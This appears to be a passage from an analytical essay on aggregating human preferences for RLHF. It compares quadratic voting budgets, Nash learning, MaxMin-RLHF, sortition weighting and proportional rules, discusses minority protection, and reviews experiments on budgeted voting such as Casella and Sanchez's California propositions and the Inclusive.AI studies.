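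In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Its expected margin against A is (−1 × 7 + 7 × 1)/11 = 0, and its expected margins against B and C are also zero. C is the Borda winner but has the smallest chance of being picked because it loses to B, the most likely choice.

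Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning keeps its distortion of βc/2 whatever the starting model, the permitted drift or the way the developer chooses pairs. The benchmark is the best policy within the same permitted drift. This is an advantage over RLHF, but Nash learning still can't recover information that the comparisons don't contain. If one response beats all others by majority, the lottery always picks it. In the example of the three medical answers, it would always give the blunt one, however much the two minority raters needed a warning.

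All the bounds get worse as β rises, because more consistent choices reveal less about strength of preference. If everyone always picked the response they preferred, neither Borda nor Nash learning would have a finite bound.

### The axioms that quadratic voting meets

Georgescu and colleagues compared quadratic voting with four other rules for choosing one winner. They proved that it meets the following conditions, with or without a fixed budget:

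- **Consistency:** if separate groups of voters all choose the same option, it also wins when the organiser combines their ballots.
- **Clone independence:** adding a losing near-copy of an option, which everyone likes very slightly less than the original, doesn't change the winner.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if one option beats another, it still does after a third joins the ballot and only votes for that third option change.
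- **Majority safety:** an option that at least half the voters rank first is not guaranteed to win.

The table gives their results. In approval voting, people mark every option they support, while score voting has them rate each option on a fixed scale.

| Property | Quadratic | Score | Approval | One vote each | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots show strength | yes | within the scale | no | no | no |
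| Consistency | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clone independence | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority safety | yes | yes | depends on interpretation | no | yes |
| No favourite betrayal | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Most of the proofs are short because quadratic voting adds up votes. If two groups each give an option the highest total, so does the combined group. If a new option doesn't affect the votes for the old ones, their totals and order don't change.

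A binding budget makes it hard to keep those votes fixed. Suppose three raters like only writing style X, two like only style Y, and each spends 100 credits in proportion to their utilities. X wins by 30 votes to 20. If a near-copy of X is added to the ballot, X's supporters split their credits and X gets 21.2 votes, still enough to win. With two near-copies, each version of X gets 17.3 votes and Y wins. X's supporters could prevent this by agreeing on one version, but voters under the one-vote rule could do the same, and that rule still fails clone independence.

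Irrelevant alternatives cause the same problem. Adding the decoy proposal about drug interactions lowered medical caution's margin from +7.1 to −1.4, although no rater's view of caution had changed. Georgescu and colleagues' theorem is correct under its assumption, but that assumption fits score voting better than it fits a fixed budget, because rating a new option in score voting uses up nothing.

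A developer can't remove this weakness without losing the benefits of a budget. If each question had its own credits, adding a question wouldn't change the votes on the others, but raters would spend all of each question's credits, and the result would only count how many raters favored each answer.

Whether a majority is sure to win also depends on whether raters have other issues to spend credits on. Georgescu and colleagues' proof uses an election in which two people cast one vote each for one option and a third casts three for the other. With equal budgets and nothing else on the ballot, the first two would also cast three votes each and win. The two minority raters in the running example can pass medical caution only because the majority spends most of its credits on length and tone.

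### Strength of preference against majority rule

No rule can follow every consistent majority and also let a minority win because its preferences are stronger. With five raters and two responses, the majority's order is always consistent, so pairwise majority consistency requires the majority to win. A 3–2 majority opposes medical caution, but it wins by 7.1 votes under the quadratic budget, so the budgeted reward fails the axiom. Adding up utilities or averaging honest scores would fail it for the same reason.

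Pareto optimality doesn't create this conflict. If every rater prefers one response and votes in proportion to utility, every vote on that pair favors it, and so does the average. Budgeted votes can also fix the failure of linear rewards described above. Suppose the three raters each spend 100 credits across the three training pairs, and the developer fits the reward gaps to their average votes by least squares. The weights are then 0.42 for bluntness and 1.78 for detail, and N scores 3.1 points above M, which matches every rater's preference.

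This works because each rater's votes are proportional to that rater's own linear reward. Their average is therefore also a linear reward, which the model can fit exactly. The repair requires honest votes, preferences that are linear in the features, and the same comparisons for every rater. Strategic raters can still bury an option that nearly everyone likes if they expect it to lose.

The welfare guarantee is weaker. Distortion has no limit unless everyone's list of utilities has the same length. Suppose three raters value a blunt answer at 0.01 and a cautious one at 0, two value the cautious answer at 1 and the blunt one at 0, and the ballot contains no other question. All five spend their whole budgets on it, and the blunt answer wins by 30 votes to 20, with an average utility of 0.006 instead of 0.4. The ratio between these averages is about 67, and it keeps growing as the majority's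 utility for the blunt answer approaches zero. Ordinary noisy comparisons would do better here, because at β = 5 the three nearly indifferent raters would choose almost at random and the cautious answer would get about 69 percent of the labels.

Majority rule has practical advantages over a budget. It needs only simple comparisons, with no common scale for different people's stakes, and nobody gains by lying about a single pair. But it ignores how much the minority has at stake. A developer who thinks that should matter has to give up pairwise majority consistency. Pareto failures are harder to defend, because when all raters agree on a pair, correcting its order would please every one of them.

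Developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where every pair of responses has exactly one label and those labels form a consistent order. A reward model that can give each response any score then reproduces that order, so RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency. The paper suggests this helps explain why RLHF works well despite its failures.

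But the "majority" in this result is a single rater. Suppose the developer sends each pair of the three medical answers to one of the five raters, chosen at random. The labels put A, the majority's favourite, first only 36 percent of the time and B first 40 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, they form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so all three answers get the same reward even though everyone prefers B to C. RLHF more likely succeeds because raters mostly agree on the tasks where it works, as Halpern and colleagues suggest.

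Xiao and colleagues call the result a largely incidental product of labelling costs, and recommend training on majority labels if developers start collecting several labels per comparison. This defence doesn't apply to budgeted voting, which always needs several raters per question. Training on majority labels would also discard the information about preference strength that the credits were meant to collect.

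## When a budget protects a minority, compared with other protections

With 100 credits each, two minority raters out of five can pass medical caution, but one out of four cannot. The minimum share the minority needs is therefore between 25 and 40 percent of raters, and the budget formula gives the exact figure. Some other protections ignore how strongly raters feel, while another uses estimates of each group's rewards to serve the group that is worst off. These protections can help groups that a budget doesn't protect, but they need different information.

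### The share of raters a minority needs

When all questions seem equally close, a rater's votes on a question are √B times the rater's stake in it, divided by the length of the rater's list of utilities. Call that last fraction the rater's normalised strength. It lies between 0 and 1, and its square is the share of credits the rater spends on the question. Let m be the minority's share of the raters, a the normalised strength of each minority rater and b that of each majority rater. The factor √B cancels, so the minority wins if

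m·a > (1 − m)·b, which means m > b / (a + b).

The number of raters and the strength of their preferences both matter, as Posner and Weyl also stress for votes bought with money. For medical caution, a is 6/7 and b is 1/3, so the minority must make up more than 28 percent of the raters.

A minority does best when it spends everything on one question, which makes a equal to 1. If the majority spreads its credits evenly over K questions, b is 1/√K and the condition becomes

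m > 1 / (1 + √K).

The threshold is 37 percent for three questions and 25 percent for nine. It is below 37 percent in the running example because majority raters spend only 11 percent of their credits on caution, instead of a third.

If the minority has to spread its credits evenly over J questions, the threshold on each rises to √J / (√J + √K).

| Questions the majority spreads its credits over | Minority focuses on one | Minority spreads over four | Minority spreads over nine |
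|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 25 | 17% | 29% | 38% |
| 100 | 9% | 17% | 23% |

### Minorities that a budget doesn't help

A small minority can win a question on its own only if the ballot is very long. For a minority with share m, the majority must spread its credits over more than (1/m − 1)² questions. That means more than 361 questions for a group of 5 percent and more than 9,801 for a group of 1 percent, far more than anyone could weigh against each other.

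Allies make a big difference, however. Posner and Weyl's main example is Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California by 52 percent to 48. They assume that LGBT voters, about 4 percent of the total, all opposed it, so the other voters split 52 to 44 in favour. If those other voters felt equally strongly on both sides, their votes would cancel out except for 8 percent in favour, which LGBT voters would have to outweigh. Posner and Weyl guess that an LGBT voter would have paid $20,000 to stop the ban and one of the remaining supporters $6,000 to pass it. If everyone thinks one more vote has a 0.1 percent chance of deciding the result, they buy 10 votes and 3 votes each, and the ban loses by 40 to 24. With equal credits instead of money, LGBT voters who spent all their credits on the ban would win if the other voters used less than a quarter of theirs on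 it.

Under a budget, people with many concerns are worse off than people with one. Raters with a chronic illness, for example, might want warnings, plain language, more privacy and fewer jokes about disability. As the table shows, a group like this needs 40 percent of the raters on a nine-question list, while a group with a single concern needs 25 percent.

A budget also doesn't protect a minority from a majority that is just as focused. If a equals b, the threshold is 50 percent and the result is the same as a head count. Credits therefore change the result least on the questions that both sides consider most important.

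Finally, m counts only raters, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the people who label preference data are often highly unrepresentative of users. If 40 percent of users needed medical warnings but only 20 percent of raters did, the cautious option would lose. Posner and Weyl likewise concede that quadratic voting could not have helped Black southerners under Jim Crow, because they were kept from voting.

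### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from an egalitarian rule, that society should do as well as possible by whoever is worst off. They give each group g of raters its own reward r_g and choose the policy π that maximises

(minimum over groups g of the average r_g(x, y) for responses from π) − (penalty for drift from the starting model).

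A developer without group labels can infer the groups. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Policy training then repeatedly identifies the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy towards that group's preferences. The developer still has to choose the number of groups.

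Chakraborty and colleagues first showed what goes wrong without this protection. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes, then trained one ordinary reward model on all the labels. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 70 percent of the second group's choices. This fell to 49 percent when the first group was twice as large and to 42 percent when it was ten times as large. In the ten-to-one case, the model usually gave the higher score to the response the minority liked less. Its accuracy for the majority stayed above 71 percent.

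In one test, a policy trained with MaxMin beat the starting model 60 percent of the time by the second group's standards, compared with 45 percent for an ordinary policy trained on the ten-to-one data. The first group did no worse under MaxMin, which won 57.5 percent of the time by its standards, compared with 55 percent for the ordinary policy. But the MaxMin policy learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. An ordinary policy trained on an equal mix reached 52 percent for the second group, so nearly half of the improvement came from balancing the data. In two other tests, MaxMin's lead over balanced training was only 2 to 3 points for that group, and the evaluation used 50 prompts.

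MaxMin also works poorly when the worst-off group has supplied few labels. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated an experiment in which most people want positive film reviews and a minority wants short ones. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when the minority made up about 20 percent of the data. MaxMin estimates each group's reward from that group's labels alone, and the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. A group with 1 percent of the labels therefore has an error bound about ten times as large as the full data set would give. Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn features from everybody's labels and let each group weight them differently, which raised win rates by up to 20 percent. MaxMin's weakness would disappear with enough data, unlike the threshold for a budget.

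In the running example, suppose the developer knows everyone's utilities and ignores the penalty for drift. Under MaxMin, the model adopts shorter answers and a warmer tone, and gives the cautious medical answer a fraction c of the time. A majority rater then gets 4 − c points and a minority rater gets 1 + 6c. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at c = 3/7, so the model is cautious 43 percent of the time and everyone gets 3.57 points. The result is the same whether there are two minority raters, one, or one in a thousand. In the last case, the other 999 people lose 428 points in total from the added caution, and the minority rater gains 2.6.

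MaxMin protects whoever has the lowest reward, who may not be the person with the most at stake. If the minority's utilities were ten times as large, they would gain 10 points from the other two changes alone, so the majority would become the worst-off group and the cautious answers would disappear. Adding 3 points to every score in the minority's reward model has the same effect, without changing the model's predictions about their choices. As Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge, the developer therefore needs a further assumption to decide who is worst off. Raters can also exploit the rule by pretending to dislike something they are indifferent to.

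### Matching the raters to the population

Sortition, the choice of a panel by lottery, can help groups that are underrepresented among the raters. Citizens' assemblies use it, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applies it to language models under the name Democratic Preference Optimization. The developer sets quotas for the panel. The paper's quotas cover ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with targets from US census data and a Pew survey. An algorithm then assigns a probability to each panel that meets the quotas. It makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

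The developer can draw one panel and train only on its members' labels, or keep everyone and minimise

Loss = (1/k) · Σ s_i · L_i,

where k is the panel size, s_i is rater i's chance of selection and L_i is the average loss on that rater's comparisons. Averaging within each rater first means that someone who labels a lot has no extra influence. The weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels that the lottery might draw.

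The experiment used a panel of 145 of PRISM's 1,394 raters. For the test, GPT-5.2 ranked models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed the 75 public principles from Collective Constitutional AI. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the weighted version beat ordinary training on all the data in 52 percent of comparisons, and the panel version beat it in 62 percent. The panel version also won 58 percent of comparisons with a model trained on data from 230 raters whom PRISM's creators picked to represent the United States.

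The ten-point gap between the panel and the weights is odd, since both have the same loss on average. Most of the panel's advantage probably came from something other than representativeness, such as a lucky draw or repeated training on a tenth of the data. Ordinary training counted every comparison equally, so even the weighted version's two-point lead may partly come from reducing the influence of prolific raters. Also, only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, although the quotas described the US population.

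Sortition weights correct for a group's size but not for the strength of its preferences. Suppose 40 percent of users share the minority's preferences but only 25 percent of raters do. Weighting raises the minority's share of the labels to 40 percent, so caution loses by 0.41 points of reward instead of 1.10, but a consistent majority still wins. If the developer applied the same weights to budgeted votes, caution would pass, because 40 percent is above the 28 percent threshold. However, the quotas would have to cover the trait that matters, and none of the seven concerns health.

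### Giving each view its share of the answers

A policy can sometimes give an answer other than the winning one. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two responses, one with just over half the support and the other with just under half. RLHF without a drift penalty and Nash learning both always give the more popular one. Kim and colleagues want each response to appear about as often as raters rank it first.

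Comparisons don't reveal exactly how many raters have each response as their favourite, but they do set a limit. Anyone whose favourite is response i prefers it to every alternative. So if u_i is the share of raters who prefer i to its toughest rival, no more than u_i of them can have it as their favourite. The rule gives response i the probability

π(y_i) = u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M),

where M is the number of responses. It needs no group labels or demographic data.

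With two responses, the model's probabilities match each group's share of raters exactly. It gives the cautious medical answer 40 percent of the time with two minority raters and 25 percent with one. With more responses, the probabilities may not match the shares. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, the limits for A, B and C are 8, 11 and 10 voters, a total of 29. A gets 8/29, or 28 percent, although 35 percent of voters rank it first, while C gets 34 percent although only 26 percent rank it first. Kim and colleagues proved that no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share.

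They also proved that a proportional rule can't always pick a response that beats all the others by majority vote, so developers must trade proportionality against majority support. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, RLHF's choices won 78 percent of comparisons with a random film, but some groups never got their favourite. The proportional rule's choices won 60 percent, and every group got at least 49 percent of its share. Results for a 3-billion-parameter language model were weaker. When simulated raters disagreed about style, the worst-represented group got 50 percent of its share under the proportional rule, compared with 38 percent under DPO. When they disagreed about the level of expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 percent.

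Choosing answers at random suits questions of taste better than questions of need. A patient who gets a warning about a medicine in only two out of five answers, at random, has little protection. The table compares how often the model would give the cautious answer if the developer always followed the winning side of a vote.

| Method | What the developer needs to know | Two minority raters | One minority rater |
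|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic budget | How each rater spends credits | 100% | 0% |
| MaxMin | Each group's rewards, on a common scale | 43% | 43% |
| Sortition weights, if the raters already match the population | Raters' demographics and census shares | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional rule | The share of raters who prefer each response to each other one | 40% | 25% |

Equal budgets also appear in participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend public money. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* describes the usual goal, that x percent of the voters, if they have similar wishes, should control at least x percent of the budget. One such rule, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each of n voters k/n to spend on k winners that cost 1 each, according to *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (2026). If five raters used it to choose ten principles for a model, any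 two of them would have enough budget between them for four. Nobody appears to have used the method to train a reward model.

### How much raters and merging rules change a model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured how much any of this affects a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers on gender-related topics for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. Men rated the same answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did.

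Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on the ratings of one group at a time and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. Changing how they merged the ratings had a larger effect.

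| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Switching from majority votes to all ratings lowered toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the effect of switching from men's ratings to women's. But keeping every rating also gives the model more training data, so it is fairer to compare averages with majority votes, which both leave one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45 percent more than majority voting, perhaps because an average lets a strong minority rating count. A five-point scale also did better than a binary one, at 0.242 against 0.198.

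These scores measure toxicity by an AI judge's standard, so they don't show that any minority got the answers it wanted. In the ratings, agreement on toxicity within the same gender, political or ethnic group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement. A developer who ran MaxMin with a single reward for each of these groups would therefore hide much of the disagreement inside them.

### When the intense minority is hostile

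Strong feelings can also come from a wish to control other people. Suppose 30 percent of raters want to ban the assistant from helping members of a small faith write about their religion, and spend all their credits on the ban. The faith's members are 2 percent of raters and spend all their credits against it. The other 68 percent also oppose it but spread their credits over nine questions, so they cast only 3.3 votes each on the ban. For every 100 raters, the ban wins by 300 votes to 247, although 70 percent oppose it. A head count would reject the ban, while the proportional rule would apply it to 30 percent of answers.

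The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar objection to quadratic voting in politics. Cowen supports same-sex marriage but is "more fearful of the intense preferences of minorities than not", and expects quadratic voting to help minorities with intense preferences recruit and raise money. In *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting*, Posner replies that minorities who always lose turn to strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience, so giving them a way to win by voting should make them less disruptive. Posner adds that these minorities would still try to persuade others, because extra votes quickly become expensive.

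That reply concerns the stability of a democracy and doesn't help the people the ban targets. Under a fixed budget, members of the hostile group use up their votes on the ban and have none left for the other eight questions, but the faith's members still lose. Maximizing total welfare doesn't protect them either, because a sum of utilities counts a strong wish to exclude someone in the same way as a strong need for medical warnings.

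A developer could protect a minority by keeping some questions off the ballot. Choosing which ones is difficult because almost every question about a shared model affects the answers other people get. Medical caution, for example, means that a majority sees warnings it doesn't want. One workable rule would let raters vote on how the assistant treats everyone but not on whom it may help. Whoever applies the rule gains power over the result, as does anyone who controls what is on a ballot.

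The other option is to keep some rights out of the vote, for example through a fixed rule that the assistant serves people of every faith. Posner and Weyl accept that courts would still have to enforce the rules of the game under quadratic voting, though they expect judges to matter less. They doubt that judges protect the right minorities, because judges can't measure how much a law hurts people and tend to favour groups allied with the government that appointed them. The same doubts apply to a company that writes its own list of rights. But a group of 2 percent can't rely on credits instead, because to defeat a united majority without allies, it would need that majority to spread its credits over more than 2,401 questions.

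## Experiments with people who vote on a budget

The thresholds for minorities assume that raters divide their credits in proportion to their stakes. Real voters may spend too many credits on one question, misunderstand how many credits votes require or answer carelessly. Researchers have tried budgeted voting on ballot propositions, in opinion surveys and in decisions about AI models. Their experiments show fairly well how people spend credits, but not whether budgeted votes would produce a better model.

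### Four California propositions

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They asked about four propositions that might appear on the state's November ballot, covering bilingual classes, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants first voted for or against each proposition, then divided 100 points among the four to show how important each was to them.

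Casella and Sanchez then assigned people at random to storable votes or quadratic voting. After they removed unusable answers, the groups had 306 and 313 people. To give the votes some consequence, they promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

The first group had a regular vote on each proposition and one bonus vote. The second chose among four ready-made ballots, so they did not have to do the arithmetic of quadratic voting.

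| Ballot | Weight of each vote | Total weight | Cost in credits at exact quadratic prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on four propositions | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Votes on three | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Votes on two | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| A vote on one | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Forty percent of voters chose the single heavy vote, although it was the best ballot for only 24 percent, judging by the points they had given. Fewer than 10 percent voted on all four propositions. Concentrating credits this way could reverse the result in the running example with one minority rater. If every rater put all 100 credits on one question, quadratic credits would work like linear tokens, and the minority rater would cast 10 votes for medical caution while the majority cast none against it.

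People used the bonus vote more sensibly, and 74 percent cast it on the proposition they had given the most points. Casella and Sanchez estimated that only 4 percent deliberately chose the closest contest, while 23 percent chose at random. At the end, participants saw a poll from an earlier sample and could change their answers, but very few did. This slightly eases the worry that raters will abandon questions that seem settled. However, Casella and Sanchez had picked propositions that were unlikely to end in a landslide, so nobody had to decide whether to give up on a contest they were almost certain to lose.

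Neither scheme changed any of the four results. The immigration proposition came closest. In the quadratic group, it lost by 136 people to 130 under majority voting and by 124.6 votes to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Since each person's votes on the four propositions depend on one another, each group provides only one observation. Casella and Sanchez therefore simulated 10,000 elections for each group, drawing voters at random from the participants with replacement.

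The table shows the simulations that used people's actual ballots. On the welfare scale, 0 means a coin toss decides every proposition, and 100 means the side with more points always wins.

| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 35% |
| Welfare under majority voting in the same group | 72 | 95 |
| Welfare under the new scheme | 80 | 98 |
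| Share of the welfare missed by majority voting that the scheme captured | 29% | 64% |
| Elections with a minority victory in which total welfare fell | 28% | 36% |

Both schemes did better than majority voting on average, although the differences in welfare were not statistically significant. Minorities sometimes won when they shouldn't have, but those errors lost less welfare than their other victories gained. The two columns don't show which scheme is better, because majority voting worked almost perfectly in the quadratic group. When Casella and Sanchez combined the groups and simulated three plausible ways of voting, quadratic voting produced more minority victories than storable votes (34 percent of elections, against 18) and slightly more welfare (97, against 94 for storable votes and 90 for majority voting).

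If people had used their votes ideally, storable votes would have captured 72 percent of the missing welfare and quadratic voting 92 percent. Adding a regular vote on every proposition to the quadratic ballot is one remedy for careless or overconcentrated voting. With people's actual ballots, this cut the share of elections with a minority victory from 35 to 22 percent and raised the captured share of missing welfare from 64 to 81 percent. In the combined groups, where simulated voters followed more systematic rules, it lowered the average captured share from 67 to 54 percent. Regular votes therefore look like a useful safeguard if raters concentrate their votes too much, but they reduce the benefit of the budget if raters use it well.

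Casella and Sanchez also measured inequality. They scored each person by the total points that person had put on the propositions they won, then calculated the Gini coefficient of these scores for elections with a minority victory. The coefficient is 0 when everyone does equally well. Averaged over the different ways of voting, it was lower than under majority voting in 73 percent of these elections with storable votes and 67 percent with quadratic voting. The average fall was 10 percent with storable votes and 7 percent with quadratic voting. People more often won on the questions that mattered most to them, so fewer of them lost nearly everything they cared about.

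The welfare results depend on giving every participant the same 100 points. Someone with ten times as much at stake across all four propositions counts no more than anyone else, so the study can't be used to detect the error that equal budgets cause for a lone minority rater. The simulations also draw voters independently, which rules out a group whose members share strong interests on many questions.

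### Do credits measure strength better than ratings?

A stricter test compares people's votes with something they do afterwards. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, asked a representative sample of US citizens about ten policy issues and randomly varied the method:

- One group gave ordinary ratings, from opposing a policy a great deal to favouring it a great deal.
- Another gave the same ratings and also said how important each issue was to them personally, on a five-point scale. Cavaillé and colleagues multiplied the two answers.
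- The third had 100 credits to buy votes for or against the ten policies at quadratic prices.

Participants then chose whether to give up money or time, for example by donating to a gun-control organisation or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. Ordinary ratings predicted these choices reasonably well. Adding the question about importance helped, and quadratic votes gave the most consistent improvement. Quadratic votes were particularly useful for distinguishing between people who would all have picked the end of a rating scale. For example, someone who strongly supports a policy mainly because their party does might be unwilling to spend many credits on it.

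Quadratic votes also distinguished between people who would benefit directly from a policy and people it wouldn't affect, while ordinary ratings revealed little about who would benefit. A developer asking about medical warnings would similarly want to distinguish patients who rely on the warnings from people who vaguely approve of them.

Cavaillé and colleagues tested whether people who cast more votes on an issue were more likely to act on it, so these results bear on comparisons between people as well as trade-offs within one person's preferences. Equal budgets evidently did not remove all the useful differences between people. Participants could also leave credits unspent, which may have preserved some information about those who cared little about the whole list. But donations depend on income as well as strength of feeling, and one group is unlikely to have far more at stake than everyone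 else on all ten of the varied political issues listed.

Other surveys give similar evidence. *I can show what I really like* describes two randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, one on public opinion and one on designing a computer system. It concludes that quadratic surveys are better than rating scales for learning people's relative preferences when resources are limited, if respondents have enough credits. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, compared the methods on ten policy proposals and asked people which issues they wanted information about so that they could act. They concluded that quadratic votes gave a clearer picture of the most motivated respondents, but called the evidence initial. Asking for information is also a weaker sign of commitment than giving away money.

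Quarfoot and colleagues found that answers moved away from the extremes under quadratic voting and formed something closer to a bell curve. Part of this change follows from the voting rule. A person who spreads 100 credits evenly over ten proposals can cast only about 3.2 votes on each, on a scale that runs to 10. The change is therefore not evidence that people hold moderate views or that they thought harder about the issues.

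Their records of how people used the survey show the extra effort more directly.

| | Rating scale | Quadratic votes |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the survey | 1,095 | 1,048 |
| Completion rate | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent answering | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |

Quadratic voting took 29 percent longer, not counting a 90-second introductory video. Including the video, it added about two minutes per person. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers said that stating an unbudgeted amount added 6 to 10 percent to the time for a plain comparison. The five revisions suggest that people weighed the proposals against one another.

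Two extra minutes is a small burden for a single ballot. The extra time would be harder to predict for preference labelling, because Quarfoot and colleagues used one-line proposals that people could reread at a glance. A rater moving credits between ten pairs of long chatbot answers might have to reread many of them. A short description of each disagreement, such as "warnings in medical answers", would make revisions easier, but the votes would no longer measure preferences between actual responses.

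Asking raters how important each question is may be a good compromise when a developer only wants information. It needs no budget or training video, and it produced some of the improvement in Cavaillé and colleagues' study. But raters can call everything extremely important, which matters more when their answers determine how a model behaves than when the answers only appear in a survey.

### Voting on how an image generator should behave

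The experiment closest to AI training used Inclusive.AI, a platform on which people discuss a model's behaviour and vote on changes to it. Researchers at the University of Illinois and partner universities built it with a grant from OpenAI. In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues describe the experiment, which had 183 participants, including blind users in the United States and people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan.

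Participants saw images that OpenAI's DALL·E had generated from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". They discussed the stereotypes in them with a chatbot, then with one another, and then voted on four options: keep the current model, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add tags to the request. The researchers randomly assigned participants to quadratic or ranked voting. They also varied how tokens were distributed. In some groups everyone got the same number, and in others 20 percent of the people got 80 percent of the tokens.

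The name "ranked voting" is misleading, because people in those groups also divided tokens among the options. So the experiment compares two ways of counting tokens and doesn't test whether a budget helps. The square root matters most when voters have unequal numbers of tokens. Under the 20/80 split, each favoured voter has 16 times as many tokens as each of the others, but only four times as many votes if the system takes the square root.

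*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the study, with 177 participants. The first round had 102 participants from the Global South in both versions. The second round, with blind users, had 81 participants in the earlier version and 75 in the peer-reviewed one. The table shows the average share of tokens for the two options that led in at least one group.

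| Voting method and token distribution | First round: track preferences | First round: add tags | Blind users: track preferences | Blind users: add tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 32% | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 34% | 26% | 32% | 34% |
| Ranked, equal | 32% | 21% | 36% | 41% |
| Ranked, 20/80 | 30% | 23% | 38% | 22% |

Sharma and colleagues write in the abstract of the original report that different voting arrangements led to different winners. Their main table appears to contradict this because it covers only the first round, in which tracking preferences led in all four groups. The second-round results resolve most of the conflict, since blind users then favoured tags in three groups and tracking preferences in the fourth, which combined ranked voting with unequal tokens. With equal tokens, quadratic and ranked voting had the same leading option in both rounds.

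Even these averages don't strictly identify the winners. They count each person's division of tokens equally, so they ignore the larger holdings of the favoured 20 percent. They also leave out the square root, which helps options that many people support a little.

The voting method seemed to affect how people in the first round divided their tokens. Quadratic voters gave about 15 percent of their tokens to using more information about the user, compared with 27 percent for ranked voters. Quadratic voters gave about half of this difference to other options and apparently left the rest unspent. If the method had no effect, a difference this large across the four options would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.022).

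The result stopped being significant (p = 0.107) when the researchers added an interaction term, which allows the effect of the voting method to depend on how they distributed the tokens. This is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks, because with the coding they describe, the test with the added term compares the methods only among the 49 people in the 20/80 groups, and the interaction itself was far from significant (p = 0.93).

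A more serious problem is that people in each condition discussed in a separate forum before voting. One persuasive participant could have shifted a whole group, but the test treats all 102 people as independent. In addition, the voting method had no significant association with the division of tokens among the blind users (p = 0.37).

### Whether people found the vote fair

Participants in Sharma and colleagues' experiment rated quadratic voting as fairer than ranked voting, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.037). They scored it lower on participatory democracy (p = 0.044) and civil liberties (p = 0.022). They also scored it lower on liberal democracy and judicial constraints on the executive, but these differences were not significant at the 5 percent level.

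The democracy questions came from V-Dem, a project that measures democracy in whole countries. It is hard to know what people had in mind when they rated judicial constraints in a vote about an image generator. The researchers also tested 23 ratings, so at least one significant difference would be likely even if the voting method had no effect. The fairness result is the easiest to interpret, but it needs to be replicated.

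*Aligning AI with Public Values*, by Sharma, Potter and colleagues, reports a second Inclusive.AI experiment, in which 114 people in the United States voted on how a language model should interpret a video of a 2020 presidential debate. The option to provide more specific facts received the highest average share of tokens in all four conditions, ranging from 33 to 43 percent. Average satisfaction was highest for quadratic voting with unequal tokens, at 4.17 out of 5, and lowest for quadratic voting with equal tokens, at 3.89. This last result is in some tension with the first experiment, in which people considered quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic.

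Sharma and colleagues go further in the 2026 version, claiming that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants much more influence than one person, one vote would have. The experiment can't support this. None of the groups used one person, one vote, and every participant belonged to a population the researchers regarded as underserved, so there was no dominant majority to outvote.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* says the tokens captured how strongly people felt, but they did so only in a limited sense, because everyone voted on a single proposal and had no other question to spend tokens on. A participant who hardly cared about stereotypes could divide their tokens in exactly the same way as one who cared deeply.

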